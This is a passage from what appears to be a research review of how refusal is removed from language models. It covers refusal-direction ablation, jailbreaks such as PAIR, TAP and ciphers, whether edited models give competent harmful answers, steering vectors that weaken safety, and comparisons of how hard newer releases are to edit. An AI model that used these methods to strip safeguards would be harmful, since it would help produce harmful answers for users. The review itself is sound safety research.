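Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a model that preference training had made less toxic. The model had learned to bypass the components that produce toxic text, but the training had not erased them. Arditi and colleagues cite the study because scaling a few weights was enough to undo the change. The study is more an analogy than direct evidence about refusal, because avoiding a word is simpler than declining a request. It does show that training can change a model's behaviour while leaving the old capability in place.

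The geometry of the model's representations helps to explain why removing refusal costs so little. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of representations really occupies:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance along one independent direction. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. At the token where the model commits to an answer, the ratio was between 8 and 15 in all four models tested, although each representation has thousands of entries. In OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS, the refusal direction was among the 10% of directions with the least variance, so removing it takes away very little of the variation between texts.

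The studies disagree about how much of this mechanism comes from safety fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues ran four base models on harmful and harmless requests and found that activations on the harmful ones already lined up with the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. They concluded that safety fine-tuning repurposes an existing direction. In OLMo 3, the direction computed from the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with that of the finished assistant, about twice the level expected by chance. The similarity stayed flat through the last part of pretraining. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* therefore calls the refusal mechanism largely a new construction.

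Both findings can be true because the two studies measured different things in the base model. Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by (1, 6.4) in the base model, and the assistant's refusal direction is (1, 0). The cosine between the two is about 0.15. Harmful requests still score one unit higher than harmless ones along the assistant's direction, but most of the difference is in the other dimension. Fine-tuning could build refusal on the small difference that already exists along the assistant's direction. This fits the result from Du and colleagues, where removing the base model's direction from the assistant left nearly all of its refusals in place.

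This account also suggests that refusal would be harder to remove if the decision to refuse drew on the same representations that a model needs for ordinary judgement, because an editor could not delete one without harming the other. Among the models in the replication, Llama 3.1 seems to come closest to this, since the edit removed less refusal and harmed judgement more than in the others. But Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the same model's refusals with a fuller edit, and they did not measure the effect on its judgement.

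## Whether edited models give competent harmful answers

A model that no longer refuses but keeps its general ability should answer a harmful request about as well as it answers anything else. This is hard to check directly because a grader needs to know the right answer to a dangerous question, so researchers have used harmless questions as stand-ins. Much of the evidence comes from jailbreak prompts, which can degrade answers in ways that an edit does not.

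### Answers that comply but do not help

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, could not reproduce an earlier paper's claim that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. The answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent. They then collected human ratings of 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave scores that averaged 0.48 higher than the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

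A jailbroken model's harmful answer might be useless because the model is still partly refusing, or because the jailbreak has made it less able. To measure the effect on ability alone, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusal was not a factor. They gave jailbroken harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained away its refusals, and gave GPT-4o jailbroken MMLU questions, which it has no reason to refuse. In both settings, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in aligned models tended to lower scores the most.

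Many of these jailbreaks disguise the request by translating it, encoding it or putting it in a story, so the model has to work out the original request before it can answer. An edit doesn't change the request, so an edited model's answers should get worse only if the edit damages the model. The StrongREJECT result is therefore a good reason not to count non-refusals as successes, but it is weak evidence that edited models answer badly.

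A high score does not show that a model is dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing answers would do no harm. A model that gets full marks may give its user little that a search engine would not.

### Mathematics as a forbidden subject

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measure how jailbreaks affect a model's accuracy without needing dangerous answers. They choose a subject with known solutions, such as school mathematics, and measure how often the model gets it right. They then make the model refuse questions on that subject, use a jailbreak to overcome the refusal, and check the answers against the solutions. They attribute any drop in accuracy from the original model to the jailbreak.

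The experiments used three methods to make a model refuse. The first was a system prompt forbidding the subject, and the second was fine-tuning on example refusals. The third was rewording arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety fine-tuning led it to refuse. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of mathematics questions under the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems.

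The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 600 of 1,000 problems, 450 of them correctly. Its accuracy on those 600 is 450/600, or 75%, and the tax is (93.9 − 75)/93.9, or about 20%. The 400 unanswered problems lower the jailbreak's success rate but do not affect the tax.

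The largest tax was a 92% relative loss of accuracy on mathematics, which would leave a model that started at 93.9% with about 7.5% of its answers correct. PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, reduced accuracy the most. A plain instruction in the system prompt that cancelled the earlier ban caused no measurable loss. Fine-tuning the refusal away and filling the prompt with examples of compliance also preserved most of the accuracy. The results of these three methods show that the model still had the ability after it had learned to refuse, so the losses under PAIR and TAP came from the jailbreaks.

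PAIR was also among the most effective methods in the StrongREJECT tests, so the drop in accuracy it causes is surprising. However, StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a wrong solution can be both, whereas Nikolić and colleagues graded whether answers were correct. Rewriting the prompt is also riskier for a mathematics problem than for a general request, because changing one detail can change the answer. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, but they also show cases in which the jailbroken model reaches a wrong result through its own reasoning.

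Jailbreaking reduced accuracy less when the refusals came from real safety fine-tuning. On the reworded problems, PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in accuracy for any method was 26%. This setting is closer to an actual harmful request, so the 92% figure should not be generalized to all jailbreaks.

Steering and directional ablation were not among the eight methods. Fine-tuning is the most similar, since it also changes the model and leaves the question alone, but its results would tend to overstate how well edited models answer because the fine-tuning used correct question-and-answer pairs from the forbidden subject. The closest result for ablation is in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, where the edit barely reduced multiple-choice recall. Strong steering is likely to reduce performance more, as it did in the tests by Nguyen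 and colleagues.

The fine-tuned version of the mathematics test is probably better for ablated models, because an ablated model may still obey a ban in its system prompt, as Llama 2 often did.

### The tax in more capable models

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that jailbreaking reduces accuracy less in larger models. For most jailbreak methods, the drop was similarly large in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Harder mathematics problems did not consistently make the drop larger.

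In a later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about capability. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning.

The disagreement probably comes from differences in the jailbreaks tested. Nineteen of the 28 were ciphers, which encode a question without losing any of it. A capable model can decode the cipher and answer normally, and Zhu and colleagues found some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could read and Haiku 4.5 could not. But if a rewritten prompt has lost or distorted part of the question, even a more capable model cannot recover that part. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept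 the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would, so the remaining loss looks smaller than it would for a casual user.

Performance fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all models, it fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and by 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks. This may be because small errors accumulate over a long task, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

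They recommend that a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a model is safe to release) not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable. This advice applies more strongly to edits, because they don't require the model to decode anything.

### Two tests of edited models

Young cites two studies of edited models to support the remark that "compliance is also not competence". The papers support it less evenly than his summary suggests.

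In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) ablated a single refusal direction in three small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the average score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The security score comes from 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing flawed code, while the unsafe compliance score comes from 10 requests for misuse. An answer raises the unsafe compliance score if it contains procedural language and does not refuse, whether or not the procedure would work. The study did not grade the models' harmful answers for competence, so it does not show that they were incompetent.

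The edit also had little room to raise scores on the security tasks, because the unedited models refused only 17% of them. If a refusal scores zero, the unedited models averaged about 0.55 (0.46/0.83) on the tasks they attempted. If they were as good at the refused tasks as at the others, removing every refusal would have raised the overall score only to about 0.55. The edit lowered refusals to 11%, which predicts a score of 0.49 (0.89 × 0.55), almost exactly the measured 0.50.

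Even that small gain may be noise. Removing a random direction also lowered refusals to 11%, with a score of 0.47, and so did telling the models that the work was authorised. In a pilot with fewer tasks, the edit made all three Qwen models worse at security, with the largest model's score falling from 0.61 to 0.53. In the main experiment, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.54 in the largest model and from 0.53 to 0.59 in the middle one, but the average implies that it fell from about 0.46 to 0.37 in the smallest.

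The rise in unsafe compliance is better supported, since the random direction left it at 0.10. The test used ten requests on each of three models, so unsafe answers rose from 3 out of 30 to 14. A broader edit that removed four directions scored 0.51 on security with no increase in unsafe compliance. David and Gervais saw the same contrast when they repeated the test on one model with different random seeds.

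David and Gervais also trained the models on 240 examples of security work, which raised the score to 0.87. The training data were synthetic and fixed rules scored the answers, so the models may partly have learned what a high-scoring answer looks like, and the increase does not prove a large hidden ability. On four repair tasks checked by running the code, the trained model passed two and the unedited model passed one.

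Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, ran a test in which the unedited models refused much more often. To create training examples for programs that detect security flaws, they asked models to add one specified flaw to safe Python code. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, on 20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets, and ran everything three times. Three automatic tools checked each result, and two of the authors reviewed everything the tools flagged.

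| Model size | Code | Refused before edit | Succeeded before edit | Succeeded after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion | Short | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion | Longer | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion | Short | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion | Short | 100% | 0% | 97% |

After the edit, refusals were at or near zero in every model. The largest model had previously refused every request, which made it look incapable of the task, but it now succeeded at nearly all of them. The smallest model had rarely refused before the edit, and its success rate did not improve. It often copied the safe code and only added a comment, or changed the wrong part.

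Carleo and colleagues conclude that the edit lets the model use an ability it already had, without changing that ability. Their best evidence is the 7-billion-parameter model's performance on longer code. Before the edit, it succeeded in 13 of the 16 cases where it answered (81%), and afterwards it succeeded in 90% of all cases. But on short snippets, the success rate among answers fell from 99% to 89%, a loss of about 9% by the jailbreak-tax formula. Results varied enough between repeated runs that neither change is strong evidence.

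"Limited by model size" also overstates what three models from one family can show. The large difference in success is between the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Above that, success is close to its ceiling because the task is easy and the prompt says what to change. Carleo and colleagues did not test whether the altered programs still worked. Adding a known flaw to a program is also far simpler than finding an unknown one, so high scores on this task do not show that an edited 14-billion-parameter model would be much use to a skilled attacker.

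### How much ability refusal was hiding

One reading of these results is that refusal hid little ability, because small models have little to hide. The other is that the tests could not have revealed much. A rough calculation helps to choose between them:

gain in score ≈ share of tasks newly answered × success rate on those tasks

For David and Gervais this gives 0.06 × 0.55, or about 0.03, close to the gain of 0.04 they measured. Their models answered only a few more tasks after the edit, so the gain had to be small however capable the models were. The second reading therefore fits their study better. The 3-billion-parameter coding model is a better example of the first reading, since it failed at least half the tasks while refusing almost none. Neither reading fits the 14-billion-parameter model, because refusal had hidden nearly all of its ability at this task.

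If small models give poor harmful answers because they lack the ability, the same edits become more dangerous as open-weight models improve. If the tests are too weak, developers cannot rely on even their already released models to give poor answers. A stronger test would use tasks that the model has been shown to be able to do but almost always refuses before the edit, as in the mathematics experiments. It would also include long tasks, where a slightly damaged model is most likely to fail.

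In the Qwen coding family, larger models refused more often and were also more capable once they stopped refusing. If that pattern holds more widely, the models that look safest by their refusal rates before editing will be the ones most able to give competent harmful answers afterward.

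## Safety audits of steering meant for other purposes

Developers also steer models for purposes unrelated to harm, such as getting every answer in a fixed format. To check whether this makes a model less safe, researchers add a steering vector made for such a purpose to an aligned model and give the model harmful requests. If the steered model answers more of them than the original did, the steering has unintentionally weakened its tendency to refuse.

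Steering that accidentally weakens refusal matters mostly for models that a company runs on its own servers. Someone who can edit a model's representations can already remove refusal directly. But if the company does the steering, everyone who uses the model gets the steered version, including people who can only send it text.

### Steering for format and personality

JSON is a standard data format that lets other programs read a model's answer. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made a JSON vector by averaging how a model's representations changed when a request also asked for JSON. Adding this vector in Llama 2 7B Chat raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. It also raised the share of harmful answers to 400 harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%, according to the HarmBench classifier.

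The likely cause is how the answer begins. JSON opens with a bracket, so a model that has started writing JSON has already passed the point where it would normally apologise and refuse. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens, where Qi and colleagues had located most of the effect of safety fine-tuning.

A second vector, meant to reduce needless refusals, raised the success rate of harmful requests in Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. This is less surprising, because the vector came from contrasting refusing and complying answers to harmless instructions, which makes it close to a reversed refusal direction. The benefit was small, since the original model refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests and the steered model refused none.

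The compliance vector raised an automated jailbreak method's success rate on Llama 2 from 77% to 95%, and the JSON vector raised it to 89%. Two other jailbreak methods also succeeded more often on the steered model, but with 50 requests each, chance could explain those differences.

The broadest audit covers personality traits. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They steered each one towards nine traits:

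- sycophancy
- openness
- self-awareness
- a survival instinct
- hallucination
- short-sighted pursuit of reward
- acceptance of correction
- willingness to coordinate with other AI systems
- opposition to LGBTQ rights

To make each vector, the researchers ran the model on multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that fits the trait and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the differences. They then gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside two simple, widely known jailbreak templates.

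Without steering, Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests. Steering the model towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple template raised it to 80%.

This example is far from typical. In the same model, steering alone changed the success rate by an average of 3.3 points over all traits and strengths, and Li and colleagues describe changes below 15 points as the norm across the six models. With the templates, the average change was between 15.6 and 20.6 points. Steering also accounts for only part of the 80%. The largest increase it caused in any condition was 57 points, so the template alone must have succeeded at least 23% of the time.

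A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering would affect responses to harmful requests. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made harmful requests succeed more often, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems or against LGBTQ rights made them succeed less often. Steering against LGBTQ rights also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

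The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told to count misleading answers as successful attacks even when they were otherwise harmless, which could inflate the figures for a vector that promotes hallucination. The evidence that steering left general ability intact is weak. Gemma 7B scored 22% on MMLU before any steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test was probably not measuring its knowledge. On a trivia test, each of the four Qwen models kept the same score to one decimal place under every vector and strength reported, which would be surprising if the steering had been active.

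### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. Adding a vector v at strength c changes a representation's component along the refusal direction r by c(r·v). Suppose a harmful request has a component of 6 along r, and v has length 10 and a cosine of −0.3 with r. Steering then lowers the component to 3 at strength 1 and to 1.5 at strength 1.5. A vector with a positive cosine would raise the component and make the model refuse more.

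To test this, they compared each vector's cosine similarity with r to how quickly harmful success rose with steering strength. With one of the templates, cosine similarity accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. It accounted for only 2% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, although the relation was strong in that model under the other conditions. Each figure is based on only nine vectors.

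Reversing a steering vector from v to −v also roughly reversed its effect on safety. This is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, because if steering only impaired the model in general, v and −v should reduce safety about equally.

The more direct test was to remove the overlap. Li and colleagues subtracted from each steering vector its own component along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − r(r·v)

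This applies directional ablation to the vector instead of to the model. With v′, the average effect on harmful success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, whereas it should have disappeared if the overlap caused all of it. In Qwen2.5 14B with the same template, for example, the effect fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

So the cosine predicts the effect very well, but the component it measures accounts for only a small part of that effect. This may be because r is an imperfect estimate of the direction that controls refusal. Suppose that direction is t, and r has a cosine of ρ with it. If a steering vector points directly opposite t, removing its component along r leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the push against refusal. A reduction of 20% would then correspond to ρ² = 0.2, or a cosine of about 0.45, which is within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language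 Models* found between directions for different kinds of refusal. The calculation is only illustrative, since success rates needn't change in proportion to the push.

Li and colleagues similarly explain this by proposing that refusal occupies several dimensions. They add that later layers may rebuild a component along r from the rest of the vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) suggests that a better-chosen subtraction can preserve more of the model's safety. Its method searches for the part of a vector that weakens safety, while requiring that the steering keep its intended effect. The paper reports that this part contributes little to that effect.

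### Random directions

If most of the effect remains after the overlap is removed, perhaps any large enough vector would weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this by adding random vectors, which have no meaning or intended effect. They tested 1,000 for each model on harmful requests. Their judge counted nonsense as safe, so gibberish did not inflate the results.

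The first version of the paper reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version replaces that range with 1% to 13%. In the first version, steering with harmless but meaningful features, extracted automatically like those Anthropic steered, seemed to raise harmful compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. The later abstract describes the two kinds of steering as having "comparable" potential for harm.

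This seems to contradict the experiments that removed random directions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablating any one of five random directions changed the outcome for none of 100 harmful requests. Bad luck in choosing the directions probably doesn't explain this. If random ablations changed even 1% of outcomes, five directions and 100 requests should have produced about five changes.

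Ablating a random direction changes a representation far less than adding the vectors Korznikov and colleagues used. A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given representation, so the component that ablation removes is typically 1/√d of the representation's length, where d is the number of entries. With 4,096 entries, that is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average representation, so their changes were 48 to 128 times as large. Ablation would have to remove about 2,300 of the 4,096 dimensions, chosen at random, to match the smallest of these changes.

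Adding a vector at least as long as the model's representation can weaken refusal even if the vector doesn't point against the refusal direction. Suppose the representation has length 1 and a random vector of length 1 is added at a right angle to it, giving a sum of length √2. Models rescale their representations before each layer uses them. Rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks all the original content, including its component along the refusal direction, to 1/√2, or 71% of its former size. With a random vector of length 2, the original content shrinks to 1/√5, or 45%. The model may then fail to refuse some requests that it would otherwise have only just refused.

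The same shrinkage affects everything else the model needs to answer, which would explain why compliance did not keep rising with steering strength. Korznikov and colleagues found that very strong steering made the answers incoherent.

The two findings are therefore consistent. Models still refuse when a small, arbitrary component of their representation is removed, but they sometimes fail to refuse when an arbitrary vector dominates the whole representation. Neither result shows that random steering of moderate strength is dangerous.

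Li and colleagues' trait audit did not include random vectors of the same length as a baseline, so general disturbance could account for part of the effect that remained after they removed the overlap. The reversal under −v suggests that this part is small. At the much larger steering strengths in *The Rogue Scalpel*, general disturbance may cause most of the effect, which would explain why meaningful features did no more damage there than random vectors.

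### Plain and disguised requests

Reducing over-refusal is a natural use of steering, and it tests how precise steering can be, because the model should answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous while still refusing harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call this precision *specificity* and divide it into three kinds. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps the behaviour most closely related to the one being changed, in this case refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means it keeps that related behaviour under unfamiliar or adversarial conditions, such as when a harmful request is preceded by a jailbreak text.

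The study tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The data for the steering vectors included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the models would keep refusing such requests. The table shows the results for the simplest method, a difference of averages. "Safe" means that Llama Guard 2 did not label the answer harmful.

| Model | Harmless look-alikes answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe with jailbreak text added |
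|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

General ability mostly held up as well. On jailbroken requests, though, safety fell in every model with every method, by 5 to 30 points. (Goyal and Daumé describe the drop in Llama 3.1 8B as 35–55%, which is relative to the starting value of 55%. In points it is 19 to 30.)

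Steering meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests can make a model answer jailbreaks even while it still refuses plain harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2 on some internal measure of danger. A plain harmful request scores 6, a harmless look-alike scores 2.5, and a harmful request in a jailbreak scores 3 because the jailbreak text makes it look more innocent. The model refuses all three. If steering lowers every score by 1.5, the look-alike drops to 1 and the model answers it, as intended. The model still refuses the plain harmful request, which drops to 4.5, but it answers the jailbroken one, which drops to 1.5. A test that used only plain harmful requests would find no loss of safety.

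The representations of Qwen2.5 7B fit this account. When Goyal and Daumé plotted them along their two directions of greatest variation, harmful requests with jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A plot of two dimensions out of several thousand can't establish the account, but the account also agrees with the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a jailbreak string suppressed the refusal direction.

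To avoid the problem, one of the five methods makes the over-refusal direction perpendicular to the genuine-refusal direction before removing it. This reduced robustness less than the difference of averages did in all four models, but Llama 3.1 8B still lost 25 points. If a model represents a disguised harmful request much as it represents a harmless look-alike, no single direction can reliably separate the two.

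These results look milder than those of Xiong and colleagues, whose compliance vector greatly weakened refusal of plain harmful requests. The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the steering strength. Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless look-alikes and compliance with harmful requests, as a careful developer would. Their finding that steering preserves refusal of plain requests is therefore partly a result of that choice. Refusal weakened on jailbroken requests, which they did not use to choose the strength.

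They found the same pattern with a different target, so the weakness isn't limited to refusal. Steering made models more faithful to a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models still answered correctly without a document, but irrelevant documents misled them more often.

### Side effects beyond refusal

An audit that tests only harmful requests can miss other changes in behaviour. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for measuring how steering one behaviour affects others. The steered behaviours are harmful answers, social bias and hallucination. The benchmark also measures ten behaviours that are not steered, including sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and the model's tendency to describe itself as human.

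The benchmark plots two quantities against each other. *Effectiveness* is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the steered behaviours:

effectiveness = average of (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half the remaining distance to 1, so it counts as 0.5. For harmful answers, "improvement" means the model gives more of them, because most earlier work on steering refusal had that aim. *Entanglement* measures how far the scores on all other behaviours shift. An ideal method would have high effectiveness and no entanglement.

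None of the five methods came close to this ideal on Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Directional ablation was the most effective but also had the most side effects. A variant that sets the component along the ablated direction to its average value for contrasting inputs, instead of to zero, was somewhat less effective but had noticeably fewer side effects.

Earlier studies of refusal mostly used TruthfulQA and reasoning tests to check for damage. Siu and colleagues found relatively small changes on those tests but larger ones in social behaviour, such as sycophancy. Ablation may therefore have more side effects than the small losses on standard tests suggest. However, the social tests have only 110 prompts each, which gives a standard error of up to about 5 points, and the answers stopped after 64 tokens. A high entanglement score also doesn't mean that the model got worse, since a shift can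 be in either direction.

Most of the best trade-offs came from *conditional steering*, which adds the vector only when a request's representation resembles the kind the steering is for. It often removed much of the entanglement while leaving the steering nearly as effective. A developer could use it to avoid adding a vector meant for something else to plain harmful requests. It would probably protect less well against jailbroken requests, because these can resemble the harmless requests that trigger the steering.

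### Vectors from narrow fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could produce the same effect in a model without that fine-tuning.

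They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same programming requests, and averaged the differences between their representations. They then added the resulting vector to the original model and gave it harmful requests on many topics. The table shows the share of answers to the StrongREJECT requests that were both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
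|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports also raised the rate in Qwen3.5 27B. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not produce comparable increases, so the effect depends on the content of the training.

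Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than the fine-tuning it came from, but this result depends on amplifying the steering. At strength 1, which adds the average change that fine-tuning made at the steered layers, only 0.3% of answers from Qwen3.5 27B were harmful and coherent. The table uses strength 3. In a separate series of tests, the rate peaked at 37.4% at strength 2.5, fell to 12.8% at strength 3, and reached zero at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. Cao and colleagues point out that the model had stopped making sense at strength 5, so a low rate of harmful answers under strong steering does not show that a model is safe.

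It is also doubtful whether the study measured emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it as a condition in which a model may volunteer harmful views in answer to open questions while still refusing direct harmful requests. StrongREJECT and the study's other main test consist of direct harmful requests. The results therefore show that a vector from a narrow, unrelated task can weaken refusal on many topics, which is different from emergent misalignment.

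### Steering strength and actual use

The practical importance of these findings depends on how many deployed systems use steering, and none of these studies has data on that. Several describe steering as popular or practical for deployment but give no figures. Their results therefore provide no basis for estimating how many people are talking to a model that steering has made less safe.

The strengths are also hard to compare because each study measures them in its own unit. Li and colleagues used up to 1.5 times the average difference between two opposite answers, Cao and colleagues mostly used 3 times the change from fine-tuning, and Korznikov and colleagues scaled their vectors to the length of the representations. A strength is realistic if it gives the developer the intended benefit and the model still works well. By that standard, the tests of over-refusal are the most realistic, since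 Goyal and Daumé chose the strength for its usefulness and measured the benefit. Random vectors have no benefit, so no strength is realistic for them. Their results are best treated as a stress test.

A developer would want to know how much safety is lost for each unit of benefit. In Llama 2, the JSON vector raised valid answers by 13 points and harmful answers by 11.5 points. Whether that is a bad tradeoff depends on the alternatives. A written instruction to use JSON might also weaken refusal, but these audits do not compare steering with instructions that have the same aim.

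Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers rerun their safety tests on the steered model whenever the vector or its strength changes. Those tests would need to include jailbroken requests, because plain requests would have missed most of the loss that Goyal and Daumé found.

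## Comparisons across model releases and sizes

If safety fine-tuning is improving, newer models should keep more of their refusal after editing than older ones. Comparing results from separate studies can't show whether they do, because the studies used different edits, requests and judges. A developer of editing software had reported that removing a refusal direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. Young tested this claim by comparing older and newer models under the same conditions.

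### Five pairs of releases

Young took an older and a newer release from each of four families: Mistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's OLMo. These eight models have 22 to 32 billion parameters. A fifth pair is two smaller Qwen models. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

He applied two classes of edit. Direction-based edits remove one or more refusal directions, and he used three of these on each model, or four in the small pair. The optimised edit adjusts the weights to meet a stated goal, without computing a refusal direction. For every edit, an automatic search for the best version had the same number of attempts and the same limit on how much the edit could change the model's first-token predictions. He then used WildGuard to count refusals of the 972 held-out harmful requests.

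The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based figures are averages over the three or four edits. The last two columns subtract the difference that existed before editing.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the optimised edit | Direction-based, adjusted | Optimised, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13 | +11 | +34 | −2 | +21 |
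| Gemma | +1 | +5 | −26 | +4 | −27 |
| OLMo | +1 | +37 | −2 | +36 | −3 |
| Mistral Small | +18 | −1 | −1 | −19 | −19 |
| Small Qwen | +16 | +17 | +14 | +1 | −2 |

After direction-based edits, the refusal rates of newer releases ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than those of older releases. After the optimised edit, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

The adjustment matters because newer models often refuse more before editing. After direction-based edits, the newer small Qwen model refused 17 points more than the older one, but it had refused 16 points more before the edits, so they reduced refusal by about the same amount in both. The two edited Mistral models refused about equally often, but the newer one had started 18 points higher, so the edits reduced its refusal more.

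Subtraction can mislead when an edit removes nearly all refusals. The optimised edit left 5% refusal in the older Mistral model and 4% in the newer one. The adjusted figure of −19 makes the newer model look much easier to edit, mostly because it refused more requests before editing. Young therefore also calculated the share of originally refused requests that each model still refused after editing. For direction-based edits, this share was 43 points higher in the newer OLMo model and 14 points higher in the newer small Qwen model. In the other three pairs it differed by less than 7 points. OLMo is the only pair with a large increase on all three measures.

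The averages also hide wide differences between edits of the same class. In the newer of the two larger Qwen models, the refusal rate was 74% after one direction-based edit, 38% after another and 14% after the third, so an auditor who tried only the first would have called the model resistant.

### Why the answer is "not uniformly"

Young concludes that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder. The most obvious reason is that the results are inconsistent across pairs, but some of the inconsistency may be noise.

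The automatic search is partly random, so two runs can produce different edits. When Young repeated the search on the small pair, the refusal rate changed for all ten combinations of model and edit, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. With the optimised edit, the newer model's refusal rate was 14 points higher than the older model's after the first run and equal to it after the second.

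From these repeats he estimated that a single run has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two models, each edited once, then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. Randomness in the search is therefore an unlikely explanation only for differences above roughly 26 points. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons between individual edits in the four larger pairs show a difference that large.

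The OLMo result is the most certain, with a 95% interval of 22 to 52 points, partly because averaging over three edits reduces the noise. Each optimised-edit result comes from a single run per model, so those intervals are much wider, at 9 to 60 points for Qwen and −52 to −0.5 points for Gemma. Four of the ten unadjusted differences after editing have intervals that exclude zero.

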